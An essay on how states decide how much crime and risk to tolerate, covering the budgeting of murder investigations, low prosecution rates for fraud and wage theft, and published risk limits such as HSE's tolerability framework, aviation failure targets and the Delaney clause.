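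He had better evidence of a misfire from a study of airbags. Participants chose between a car with a 2% risk of death in a serious crash and one with a 1% risk, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag would kill the driver. More than two thirds chose the first car, nearly doubling their risk of dying in such a crash, apparently because they could not accept that a device meant to protect them might kill them. The study involves a different rule from the one about lives and money, but it shows that a strong moral feeling can lead people to choices that are bad by their own standards.

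In a reply to Sunstein, Barbara Fried asked how anyone can tell whether an intuition is only a shortcut to a moral principle or is itself a principle. We can check a guess about probability against the facts, but we can't check a belief that lives have no price in that way. Sunstein answered that people can recognise some mistaken intuitions without agreeing on a controversial moral theory. He later asked, in *Is Deontology a Heuristic*, whether the general belief that some acts are wrong despite good consequences is also a shortcut.

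Some rules that people call absolute weaken when people think about them. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied people who thought that certain things, such as old-growth forest, should never be given up for economic gain. Asking them to think of counterexamples had some effect on their views. But people may give up an absolute rule in extreme cases and still be right to follow it in normal ones.

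Both sides seem partly right about Robert. Participants may have treated his hesitation as evidence of how he would choose next time, which is a reasonable inference about someone's character. But they gave the highest ratings to a hospital manager who committed $1 million without much thought for any other patient. That is a poor way to run a hospital, and the charge of misfiring is most convincing here.

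The charge is much weaker when applied to a murder quota. Sunstein, a leading critic of moral rules of thumb, rejects selling licences for rape, theft or assault. He contrasts these crimes with pollution, some of which is a by-product of useful activities, and says that the right amount of them is zero if we ignore the cost of enforcement. That cost is the hardest problem for the view that some wrongs may not be traded against cost.

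### Murder squads have budgets

If no murder may be traded against cost, it is hard to see how a police force could ever stop hiring detectives. Every force does stop, and some murderers go free whom more detectives might have caught. Cahill uses invented figures to show how retributivists might divide a limited budget. The last column below shows the cost per month of deserved punishment, after subtracting the months that innocent people serve.

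| Crime | Offenders | Cost of each arrest | Deserved sentence | Cost per deserved month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting, caught in the act | 220 | $100 | 1 month | $100 |
| Shoplifting, got away | 220 | $450 | 1 month | $750 |
| Car theft | 280 | $450 | 30 months | $25 |
| Aggravated battery | 200 | $225 | 50 months | $5 |
| Murder | 4 | $1,080 | 225 months | $6 |

Suppose the police have $22,000. If the duty to punish is equally strong for every crime, they should punish as many guilty people as possible, which means spending the whole budget on the 220 shoplifters caught in the act and leaving all the murderers free. If the aim is the largest total of deserved punishment, the approach Cahill prefers, they would arrest about 97 people for battery and still no murderers, because each month of deserved punishment costs slightly less for battery than for murder. They would start with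 the four murderers only if the duty is stronger for more serious crimes. Those arrests would cost $4,320, and the rest of the budget would cover about 78 arrests for battery.

The last policy is the closest to what police forces do, and Cahill thinks it is consistent with Moore's position. Moore believes that the duty to punish normally outweighs other considerations but gives way when the consequences of following it are bad enough. Those consequences could be financial, or they could be a loss of liberty, as there would be if the police searched everyone's private messages for images of child abuse. On this view, there is a point at which the state may stop pursuing punishment, even for murder.

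Moore and others can reply that refusing to permit a wrong is different from having a duty to spend without limit on preventing or punishing it. Lippke's *The Nature of Retributive Justice and Its Demands on the State* explains why the costs are so different. A government can obey the rule against torture by not torturing anyone, which may mean giving up some of its plans but doesn't require a budget. Punishing the guilty always takes resources for investigations, prosecutions and prisons. A state therefore can't promise to solve every murder, even though it can promise never to permit one. Failing to prevent a death is also different from consenting to it, since someone who doesn't pay for a guard outside a neighbour's house has not agreed to the neighbour's murder.

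This reply saves the view from contradiction. A state with a limited police budget can still outlaw murder without exception, refuse to set a quota, and open an investigation into every killing it learns of. Limiting the budget differs in practice from setting a quota, although a critic might say that a finance minister who cuts the number of detectives, knowing that more people will die, has set one without admitting it. The authorities have already accepted any killing within a quota, but when only their budget is limited, they still have to pursue every killing as a crime and may have to explain why they failed.

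The reply gives no way to decide how many detectives to hire. Lippke favours a duty to punish that is stronger for serious crimes, usually weakens as a case ages, and can be outweighed by other goods only in limited circumstances. He admits he is unsure how to defend this moderate position without appealing to consequences, since the only reason to worry about the cost of punishment is that the money could do good elsewhere. According to Lippke, Moore has also come to say that the state should weigh retribution against its other responsibilities.

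Someone who refuses to put a price on life could try to treat the budget as a tragic trade-off, in which the minister compares lives with lives because money for detectives might otherwise pay for ambulances. The experiment suggests that people respect slow, careful thought about such choices. But this works only for part of the budget, because governments also use money for museums and tax cuts. At some point the minister has to decide that one more detective isn't worth the money. The view therefore limits what a state may permit or announce, and supports giving murder priority, but the size of the murder squad still depends on weighing costs against benefits.

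### Why is fraud so different?

Fraudsters intend to deceive their victims, and many know those victims can't afford to lose the money. On a retributive view they deserve punishment too, yet they are far less likely than killers to be charged.

The seriousness of the wrong explains part of the gap. Moore accepts that public money may be better spent elsewhere when a wrong is trivial, such as jaywalking. Primoratz has suggested that retribution might govern the most serious crimes, while the authorities consider only deterrence for crimes below some level of seriousness. He recognised that this proposal requires a general theory of how serious each offence is. Fraud might fall below that level, but it would be odd to group the theft of someone's life savings with jaywalking.

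The number of cases probably matters more. There were almost 8,800 estimated frauds for every recorded homicide in the year to June 2026. The police can investigate every known killing partly because killings are rare, but investigating every known fraud would take far more officers than they have. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the cost of enforcement, so it belongs to the economists' view.

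A refund corrects the victim's loss, but the bank that pays it has no power to condemn the fraudster on the victim's behalf. If the affront is what calls for punishment, as Hampton argues, the state still has a reason to punish the fraudster after the refund.

A retributivist could therefore defend putting murder before fraud, but would have to object to the practice Skidmore found, in which the authorities choose fraud cases by how viable an investigation looks. They may then pursue a clumsy offender who took £200 over a careful one who ruined a pensioner, even though the careful one deserves the heavier punishment.

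## The view that enforcement follows power and visibility

Some sociologists and legal scholars think power often explains why some offenders are so much harder to pursue than others, a question that Skidmore's finding about British fraud cases leaves open. They argue that authorities neglect a crime when the offender has influence or the victim has none. They also expect authorities to respond to harm that everyone can see, such as a stabbing in the street, and to overlook harm that victims barely notice, such as a few pence added to millions of bills.

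### Sutherland on the crimes of business

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the term "white-collar crime" in a 1939 lecture to describe crimes that respectable people of high social status commit through their work. Sutherland (1940), in *White-Collar Criminality*, noted that upper-class people made up less than 2% of those sent to prison each year. Other criminologists had concluded from such figures that poverty and its effects cause crime. Sutherland replied that they had studied only the offenders whom police and ordinary courts deal with. As an example of what they missed, he described an officer of a grocery chain who embezzled $600,000 in one year, six times what the chain lost annually in 500 burglaries and robberies.

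Sutherland offered such cases as illustrations, because nobody had accurate figures for both classes. He had firmer evidence five years later. In *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?*, Sutherland (1945) counted rulings against the 70 largest industrial and commercial companies in the United States under laws on monopoly, false advertising, labour relations, and patents and copyright. Courts and commissions had found these companies in violation of the law 547 times, and each company at least once. Criminal courts made only 49 of the rulings, or 9%. After examining the penalties available under each law, Sutherland classed 473 of the 547 as findings that a company had committed a crime.

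That label is disputable because some commissions could rule against a company without proving criminal intent. Sutherland answered that states also imprisoned people for bigamy or passing bad cheques without the full protections of a criminal trial. His count is better evidence of how cases were handled than of guilt. In nine rulings out of ten, an authority other than a criminal court had identified the company and established that it broke the law.

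Sutherland traced this treatment to the Sherman Act of 1890, which made monopolistic practices a crime but let the government ask a civil court for an order to stop them. A company that received such an order never had to appear as a criminal defendant. The bills for two further competition laws at first contained ordinary criminal procedures, but congressional committees removed them. He thought the effect, and probably the intention, was to spare businessmen the stigma of crime.

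### How influence affects a case

Many cases begin with a complaint, so authorities see little of a crime whose victims stay silent. A worker who complains about unpaid wages may lose the job, and an immigrant without papers may fear deportation. In 2017 the Los Angeles police said that Latino residents were reporting fewer crimes than a year earlier, including 10% fewer reports of domestic violence, and blamed growing mistrust of the justice system. Companies that are victims may keep quiet to get their money back. In a short series of embezzlements known to one insurer, Sutherland found that 90% were never prosecuted because prosecution would have made the money harder to recover, although the evidence in such cases was usually conclusive.

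Some victims never learn that they have lost anything. Sutherland repeated a claim that false weights and measures cost Chicago households $54 million in two years, while the city's inspector exempted shops that gave Christmas baskets to his constituents. Each household's loss was small and hard to notice, but the shops knew what an inspection could cost them, so they had a much stronger reason to seek favours than customers had to complain. Businesses can also influence the rules themselves, as they did with competition law and as AI developers do when they set their own limits on misuse.

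In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, the legal scholar William Stuntz (2001) explained why legislators and prosecutors both gain from laws that forbid more than anyone means to punish. Legislators please voters by creating new offences and harsher sentences, and they risk little by going too far because prosecutors will ignore most violations. Prosecutors, whom Stuntz called "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers", welcome the extra offences because they make guilty pleas easier to obtain. Richman's *Overcriminalization for Lack of Better Options* recounts Stuntz's point that appellate courts have few legal tools for stopping either group.

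A hypothetical case shows how the extra offences help prosecutors. A defendant has a 60% chance of conviction at trial for an offence that carries two years in prison. The expected sentence is 1.2 years, so the defendant has no reason to plead guilty in return for two years. Legislators then add an overlapping offence that carries ten years. The expected sentence at trial rises to six years, so the defendant now has reason to accept the two-year offer, which gives the prosecutor a conviction without the expense of a trial.

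Now suppose a rich defendant hires lawyers who cut the chance of conviction to 15%. The expected sentence is 1.5 years, so this defendant will refuse the offer and force a long trial. A prosecutor with a limited budget could take ten quick pleas instead. Prosecuting the poor defendant therefore costs much less, even though the law is equally broad for both.

Politics also affects which neighbourhoods the law reaches. Levin (2020), in *De-Democratizing Criminal Law*, summarises Stuntz as arguing that whiter and wealthier suburban voters support harsh laws that mainly affect poorer people of colour in cities and have little effect on the voters themselves. The legal scholar Kyron Huigens (2002), in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, agreed with Stuntz that overlapping offences give prosecutors too much power, but argued that the growth of criminal law is either not pathological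 or is pathological for a reason Stuntz missed. In both accounts, prosecutors still choose which cases to bring.

Budgets can have similar effects without any change in the law. In Chicago, violence is concentrated in parts of the South and West Sides, but the city spreads its police more evenly, according to Vital City's *Cities Aren’t Putting Police Officers Where They’re Needed Most*. An even spread gives residents of the violent areas less protection for each crime they suffer, even though it sounds fair.

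### Neglect and harshness in the same place

In *Underenforcement*, the legal scholar Alexandra Natapoff (2006) treated police protection as a public benefit that the state can withhold, and argued that poor and politically weak communities often get too little of it. They may also get too much punishment. Police can search young men on a street corner every week and still fail to find out who shot one of them. Arrest counts would make that neighbourhood look heavily policed, even though its residents have little protection against serious violence.

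The low charge rate for rape in England and Wales partly reflects difficulties with evidence, but police attitudes may affect how much evidence officers collect. Tuerkheimer, in *Underenforcement as Unequal Protection*, cites American evidence of widespread bias in officers' decisions not to pursue rape investigations. If an officer disbelieves a victim and never interviews a witness, the file will show insufficient evidence, and a statistic that attributes the failure to weak evidence would conceal the officer's decision.

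*Prosecutorial Reform and The Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) disputes the defence that each such decision is a judgement about one case. It argues that prosecutors predictably leave whole categories of crime unprosecuted, including much white-collar crime and rape. On this view, reformist prosecutors who announce that they will not charge certain minor offences are being open about a practice that other prosecutors also follow.

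### Four decades of federal white-collar prosecutions

The longest consistent count of US federal white-collar prosecutions comes from TRAC, a research centre that obtains case records from the Justice Department under freedom-of-information law. Its *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025) covers the years since 1986. Most of the cases are frauds, including health-care, tax and bank fraud.

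| Fiscal year | Federal white-collar prosecutions |
|---|---|
| 1995 (the peak) | 10,909 |
| 2011 | 10,162 |
| 2024 | 4,332 |
| 2025 | about 3,900 |
| 2026, first six months | 2,008 |

The figure for 2025 follows from the 10% fall reported by Tomaso (2026) in *Texas' top 10 white-collar crime cases of 2025*. For 2026, The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) projected a total of a little over 4,000, about half the level of 20 years earlier. That projection may have been too high, because TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* shows a six-month average 18% lower than the year before.

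The Justice Department withheld the category of 8% of all its prosecutions in 2025, according to TRAC's *Prosecutions for 2025*. That is almost 6,900 cases, more than the white-collar total. If only 6% of them were white-collar, and the department had withheld no categories the year before, the latest annual fall in white-collar prosecutions would disappear. The decline since 2011 is much more certain, because more than 90% of the withheld cases would have to be white-collar to cancel it.

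Prosecutors also turn down most of the white-collar cases that investigators bring them. In the first half of fiscal year 2025, they filed charges in 24% of these cases, down from between 30% and 50% in earlier years. The rate was 65% for all crimes, and it has exceeded 90% for immigration cases every year since 2002. Only 44 of the 4,332 white-collar prosecutions in 2024 were against a corporation.

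Prosecutors usually settle with large companies instead of taking them to trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but promise to drop it after a few years if the company pays a penalty and changes its practices. The Justice Department's Fraud Section took 15 corporate enforcement actions in 2025, including its first corporate indictments in over 15 years, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *2025 DOJ Fraud Section Year in Review*. Prosecutors are cautious because a conviction can destroy a firm and put innocent employees out of work. But this reasoning protects the largest companies most, since they employ the most people.

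Recent policy has reduced enforcement further. The Trump administration has cancelled enforcement actions it inherited against 205 corporations, according to the campaign group Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*. The number of Justice Department lawyers working on tax prosecutions fell from about 420 to 160 in a year, according to a Reuters review of court records carried in USAfrica's *U.S. tax crime prosecutions plunge following Trump administration overhaul* (2025). Officials had told prosecutors that tax investigations were "not a priority".

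The Department of Justice's Fraud Section has grown even as white-collar prosecutions overall have fallen. The department says the section had more than 200 lawyers in 2025, the most ever, and charged 265 people, over 10% more than the year before. The intended losses in those cases exceeded $16 billion, also a record. Pursuing fewer but larger frauds might prevent more harm than pursuing many small ones. But 265 defendants are only about 7% of a year's white-collar prosecutions, so the section's growth can't make up for the wider fall unless its cases are far more important than the ones prosecutors elsewhere have dropped.

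These figures fit the view that power protects offenders, but don't prove it. The decline began in the 1990s and continued under presidents of both parties. Many white-collar defendants also have modest means, such as people who use stolen identities to claim benefits. And when prosecutors turned to immigration in 2025, less powerful people gained too. Morales and Armstrong (2026), in *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*, found that the Justice Department declined to prosecute nearly 5,000 drug cases in six months, 45% more than the average under the previous three new administrations.

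### Unpaid wages

Wage theft, in which an employer pays less than the law requires, is a better test because the offender usually has more power than the victim. It is also easier to investigate than online fraud, since the worker knows who and where the employer is. David Cooper and Teresa Kroeger (2017) measured its scale in *Employers Steal Billions from Workers' Paychecks Each Year*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank partly funded by trade unions. They used a national household survey to compare workers' reported pay with the minimum wage in the ten most populous states. They estimated that about 2.4 million workers in those states were losing $8 billion a year, which suggests a national total of more than $15 billion.

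Workers get little of this back. The same think tank later found that federal and state authorities and private lawsuits recovered $3.24 billion for workers from 2017 to 2020, or about $810 million a year, which is roughly 5% of the estimated loss. The comparison is rough because people make mistakes when they report their hours and pay in surveys, and some states supplied no recovery figures. The true share could be lower than 5%, because the recoveries include unpaid overtime and other violations, while the estimated loss covers only minimum-wage violations.

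The penalties are also mild. Under the main federal wage law, an employer who deliberately underpays staff can go to prison only after a previous conviction for the same offence, while an employee who takes the same sum from the till can face prison the first time. The difficulty of proving underpayment may explain why some workers lose their cases, but it doesn't explain why legislators set such different penalties.

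### Unsolved murders

Even for murder, the crime that authorities are supposed to tolerate least, the chance of an arrest depends partly on who the victim was. *Murder with Impunity* (2018), an investigation by the Washington Post, covered more than 50,000 killings over about a decade in large American cities. Police made an arrest in 63% of the killings of white victims and 47% of the killings of Black victims.

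The gap doesn't show that detectives care less about Black victims, because cities differ in the kinds of murder they have and the number of detectives they employ. Solving a murder also often depends on witnesses being willing to testify. An article in The Washington Post (2020) describes a young man at high risk of gun violence, whom the researchers called Jay. He had little faith that police would catch his attackers or protect him from another attack, and he carried a gun in dangerous places. People in his position have little reason to testify, which leaves more attackers free and gives others less reason to trust the police. Past neglect can therefore make later cases harder to solve even if today's detectives treat every victim equally.

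### The difficulty of proof

The main rival explanation is that white-collar crimes are harder to prosecute. A murder leaves a body, and the main question is usually who did it. In a fraud case the suspect may be obvious, but prosecutors must prove that a false statement was a lie and not a mistake or an optimistic forecast. That can take accountants, months of reading company records, and help from foreign governments if the money has left the country. Immigration cases may need little more than proof of identity and a record of an earlier deportation, so it is unsurprising that prosecutors accept nearly all of them.

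A shortage of staff makes complex cases harder still. The Justice Department has lost a quarter of its lawyers (Wiggins, 2026, *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers*). A former federal prosecutor quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Matt Graves Discusses White Collar Enforcement Trends with Financial Times* (2026) blamed the fall in cases as much on staffing as on policy. But total prosecutions rose by 5.5% in 2025, and more than half were for immigration offences. The department still had the capacity to bring cases, but its leaders chose to use much of it on immigration.

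Criminal statistics also miss the work of civil regulators. In Sutherland's study, 91% of the rulings came from outside the criminal courts. A fall in prosecutions may therefore mean only that regulators have taken over the cases, but the latest American figures show little sign of that. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, brought 22% fewer actions in its latest fiscal year, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, although the agency says case counts are an incomplete measure of its work. Fines for breaches of money-laundering rules fell by 54% in 2025, according to Bantz (2026), in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*.

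### Separating power from difficulty

The ideal data would record the victim's loss, the strength of the evidence, the hours needed and the suspect's status for every case that investigators bring to prosecutors. If prosecutors charged 60 of 100 unemployed suspects but only 30 of 100 executives, in cases with equal losses and equally strong evidence, difficulty of proof could not explain the gap. Researchers rarely have such records, and *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* lists the lack of data on corporate offending among the field's main problems.

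Even with perfect records, researchers could underestimate how much power affects enforcement. Rich suspects can pay lawyers to contest every document, and companies can lobby for laws that require proof of intent, so their power can make their cases harder to prosecute. A researcher who compared only cases that were equally hard to prosecute would miss this part of their advantage.

Philip Cook, Anthony Braga and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Gun Murders Have a Higher Clearance Rate Than Gunshot Assaults?*, compared fatal and non-fatal shootings in Boston. Whether a gunshot kills depends partly on luck, so the two kinds of case often begin with similar evidence and are similarly hard to solve. Police cleared 43% of the murders but only 19% of the non-fatal shootings, mainly because detectives kept working on the murders after the first two days. Many shootings that look unsolvable are therefore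 cases on which police stopped working. The study shows that a lower clearance rate can result from less effort, but it doesn't compare victims of different races, so it can't settle why killings of Black victims lead to fewer arrests.

Hadi Elzayn and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not collect data on race. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. In the researchers' simulations, choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers, but the gap tended to grow when the authority avoided complicated returns, concentrated on wrongly claimed credits, or tried to minimise the number of audits that found nothing. An agency that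 prefers easy cases can therefore put most of the burden on poorer people, even if none of its staff intends to protect the rich.

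## The view that tolerated harm should be set as an open limit

Supporters of open limits want the state to publish how much of a harm it will accept and hold its authorities to that level. One reason is that a tax authority can unintentionally audit poor people most for years if outsiders cannot see how it picks its cases. The idea comes from safety regulation, where officials who license a dam or a chemical works know that it may one day kill someone. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how to decide when such a project is safe enough.

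### Accepted risk in the accident records

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies by trial and error. The death rates from those technologies would then show how much risk people accept, and planners could hold a new technology such as nuclear power to the same standard.

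Starr estimated each activity's risk of death per hour of exposure and compared it with the activity's benefit in money, such as what people spent on it or what it added to their incomes. He treated skiing as a voluntary risk and the electricity supply as an involuntary one, since hardly anyone can live without electricity. His best-known finding, quoted in *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), is that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. He also found that accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity twice as valuable.

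Otway and Cohen fitted new lines to Starr's data and got different results. Starr's line for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had no benefit figure for natural hazards and had placed that point arbitrarily. Without that point, accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, so an activity twice as valuable could be 64 times as dangerous. For voluntary risks the power was 1.8. The two lines crossed, so no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks holds at every level of benefit. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, and another reasonable method gave $100.

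People probably do mind an imposed risk more than a chosen one, but the thousandfold figure is not reliable. Accident records may not show which risks people accept. Otway and Cohen noted that small American coal mines had higher accident rates than large ones but generally paid lower wages. Miners who took the more dangerous, lower-paid jobs may have had no other offer.

### Asking people directly

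The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues used a survey instead. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they recruited 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their husbands. Some participants rated the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccination, handguns and nuclear power, while others rated the benefits to society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky or beneficial. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the survey, describes the design in detail.

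All the participants then judged whether each risk was acceptable. If they judged it too high, they wrote how many times safer the activity would have to be. Dividing the perceived risk by that number gives an acceptable risk. For example, if people score an activity at 50 and want it five times safer, its acceptable risk is 10. Finally, participants rated each activity on nine seven-point scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it can kill many people at once, and how well scientists understand it.

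Half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was about right, and 10% that it could be riskier. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance, because there should then have been far fewer complaints. Acceptable risk was only modestly correlated with perceived benefit (0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups).

The nine scales largely reduced to two. One, which Fischhoff and his colleagues called dread, was high for risks that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The other, unfamiliarity, was high for risks that were new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. Together they helped explain why people fear nuclear power more than cars, although cars kill and injure many more people.

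Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans online in 2013. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed, and dread still mattered, but only 26% of judgements now called for more safety. The link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Nuclear power scored 5.3 out of 7 for dread and cars 2.6, yet the people who had rated risks wanted cars to become nearly eight times safer and nuclear power only two and a half times safer. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but on average participants wanted almost no change in handgun safety. That average may hide strong disagreement. Both surveys had small samples. They are good evidence that people consider more than the number of deaths when they judge a risk, but a regulator could not derive a limit from them.

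A regulator might not want to follow such feelings anyway. In *Risk within reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argued that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers, such as terrorism or traces of carcinogens, and does too little to reduce voluntary risks, such as those from driving and diet. If they are right, a limit that follows public dread will result in avoidable deaths.

### The British framework

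Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has published figures for tolerable risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE state what levels of risk from nuclear power were tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE acknowledged that describing industrial risk as "tolerable" was new. It published its answer in 1988 and extended it to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

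Layfield's reasoning was close to Starr's. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and leave decisions about them to others. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies of ignoring this principle.

HSE defines a tolerable risk as one that society will live with to secure certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly. People may tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable. HSE's framework divides risks into three regions by a person's annual risk of death.

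| Region | Risk to a worker | Risk to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Maintain good practice, and usually nothing more |

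The top region begins at the tolerability limit, the level of risk above which an activity is not allowed, whatever its benefits. The limit for workers is high. The consultancy Risktec calculates that a person would have to make 116 hang-glider flights or 200 scuba dives in a year to reach it. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. This public limit equals the upper limit that Starr had recommended for nuclear power, but the tenfold gap between chosen and imposed risks is far smaller than his factor of 1,000.

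In the middle region, the operator must adopt every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and that the owner has to prove the disproportion. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

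Most operators can meet the duty by following recognised good practice. In harder cases they may weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, values the prevention of one death at about £2.5 million or more. It recommends that companies treat a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeds ten times the benefit.

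In an invented example, 200 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an accident there in any year. That individual risk is in the tolerable region, and it means 0.01 expected deaths a year among the 200 people. The owner considers adding an automatic shut-off valve, and then a second containment wall as well.

| Measure | Each resident's risk afterwards | Deaths prevented a year | Value at £2.5 million each | Cost a year | Cost divided by benefit |
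|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 1 in 50,000 | 0.006 | £15,000 | £60,000 | 4 |
| Wall | 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 | £5,000 | £80,000 | 16 |

An economist who held that prevention should cost no more than the harm it prevents would reject both the valve and the wall. Under the pipeline operators' factor of ten, the owner must install the valve but may leave out the wall. That would leave 0.004 expected deaths a year, or one every 250 years on average. If each resident's risk had started at 1 in 5,000, the owner would have had to reduce it or close the plant, whatever the cost.

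The choice of factor can decide whether a safety measure is required. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors have used a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, and it has no formula for risks in between. With a factor of 2, the owner could refuse the valve as well. Someone still has to judge how large the factor should be, though the framework makes that judgement explicit and favours safety.

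HSE adds a separate limit for disasters. An accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated likelihood is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant that has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of them. Each resident's risk is only 1 in 40,000 a year, which is tolerable, but the plant exceeds the limit for disasters. HSE based this limit on the risks from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament debated those risks, and ministers judged them barely tolerable after improvements.

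HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the death rate among construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The duty to keep reducing risk therefore has much more effect than the limit. HSE also acts on some risks below the lowest boundary. Domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants had not chosen the danger.

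This duty also makes HSE's limit different from a murder quota, because an employer whose risks are well within the tolerable region can still be prosecuted for omitting a reasonably practicable precaution. The framework combines elements of two of the rival views, since benefits cannot justify the highest risks, but costs are weighed for the rest. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change these principles.

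### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set their limit for individual pieces of equipment. In the United States and Europe, a manufacturer must show that any failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft is "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as no more than once in a billion flight hours. The design must also ensure that no single fault, however unlikely, can cause such a failure.

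Regulators derived the number from past accidents. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, for convenience, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided that rate equally among them.

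The target still permits some crashes. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies three million hours a year. If all 100 failures occurred exactly as often as the target allows, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every three years. Less serious failures are allowed more often, such as once in ten million hours for a failure that greatly reduces safety margins and could kill a few of the people on board.

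Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so manufacturers estimate the rate of catastrophic failure from the failure rates of components and assumptions about how pilots will respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic trim system within seconds, so it did not class such a malfunction as catastrophic. Malfunctions of the system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A strict published limit offers little protection if the company that must meet it also supplies the estimates and nobody checks them closely.

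### A rule of zero

Instead of setting a limit, legislators can forbid a risk entirely. In 1958 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. This rule, known as the Delaney clause, is appealing because officials need not estimate how many cancers an additive will cause, and a manufacturer cannot argue that its profits justify a few.

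At that time laboratories typically measured residues in parts per million. Later instruments could detect parts per billion and then parts per trillion, which made the rule stricter without any vote in Congress. For example, a food containing five parts per billion of a carcinogen could pass in 1958 and an identical food could fail twenty years later, because only the newer instruments would detect the carcinogen.

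Officials and legislators responded by making exceptions. Congress had allowed farmers to give cancer-causing drugs to animals if an approved test found no residue in the meat, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the test should be. It chose a sensitivity that would allow at most one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. Econlib, an economics website, traces the popular "one in a million" standard to the FDA's search for a number that was practically zero, and notes that each of us has about that chance of dying in any hour. Assuming a 70-year life, the FDA's figure is 70 times stricter than HSE's boundary of one in a million a year.

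In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, and after a public outcry Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label. In 1986 the FDA approved a dye that it estimated would cause, at worst, one cancer per 19 billion people, several times the world's population. A federal appeals court overturned the approval the next year. The judges accepted that the risk was trivial but ruled that the law allowed no exception.

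Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. The clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a process that, according to the agency, does not occur in humans. Officials therefore still had to choose a level of risk under the rule of zero, and they often did so in technical rules and exemptions that few voters noticed.

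### A financial regulator admits that firms will fail

Safety regulators mostly deal with accidents, but financial regulators also have to deal with dishonesty. In 2003 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated the British financial industry until 2013, published *Reasonable Expectations: Regulation in a non zero-failure world*. The paper used "failure" to mean misconduct as well as insolvency. The FSA wanted to correct the public belief that every collapse or scandal proved the regulator had failed.

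The FSA argued that it could not prevent every failure and should not try. The necessary rules and inspections would cost firms and their customers too much, and would discourage competition and new products. It aimed for the fewest failures compatible with a competitive and innovative market, and put most effort into preventing those that would damage public confidence. Supervisors therefore paid close attention to large firms and comparatively little to small ones.

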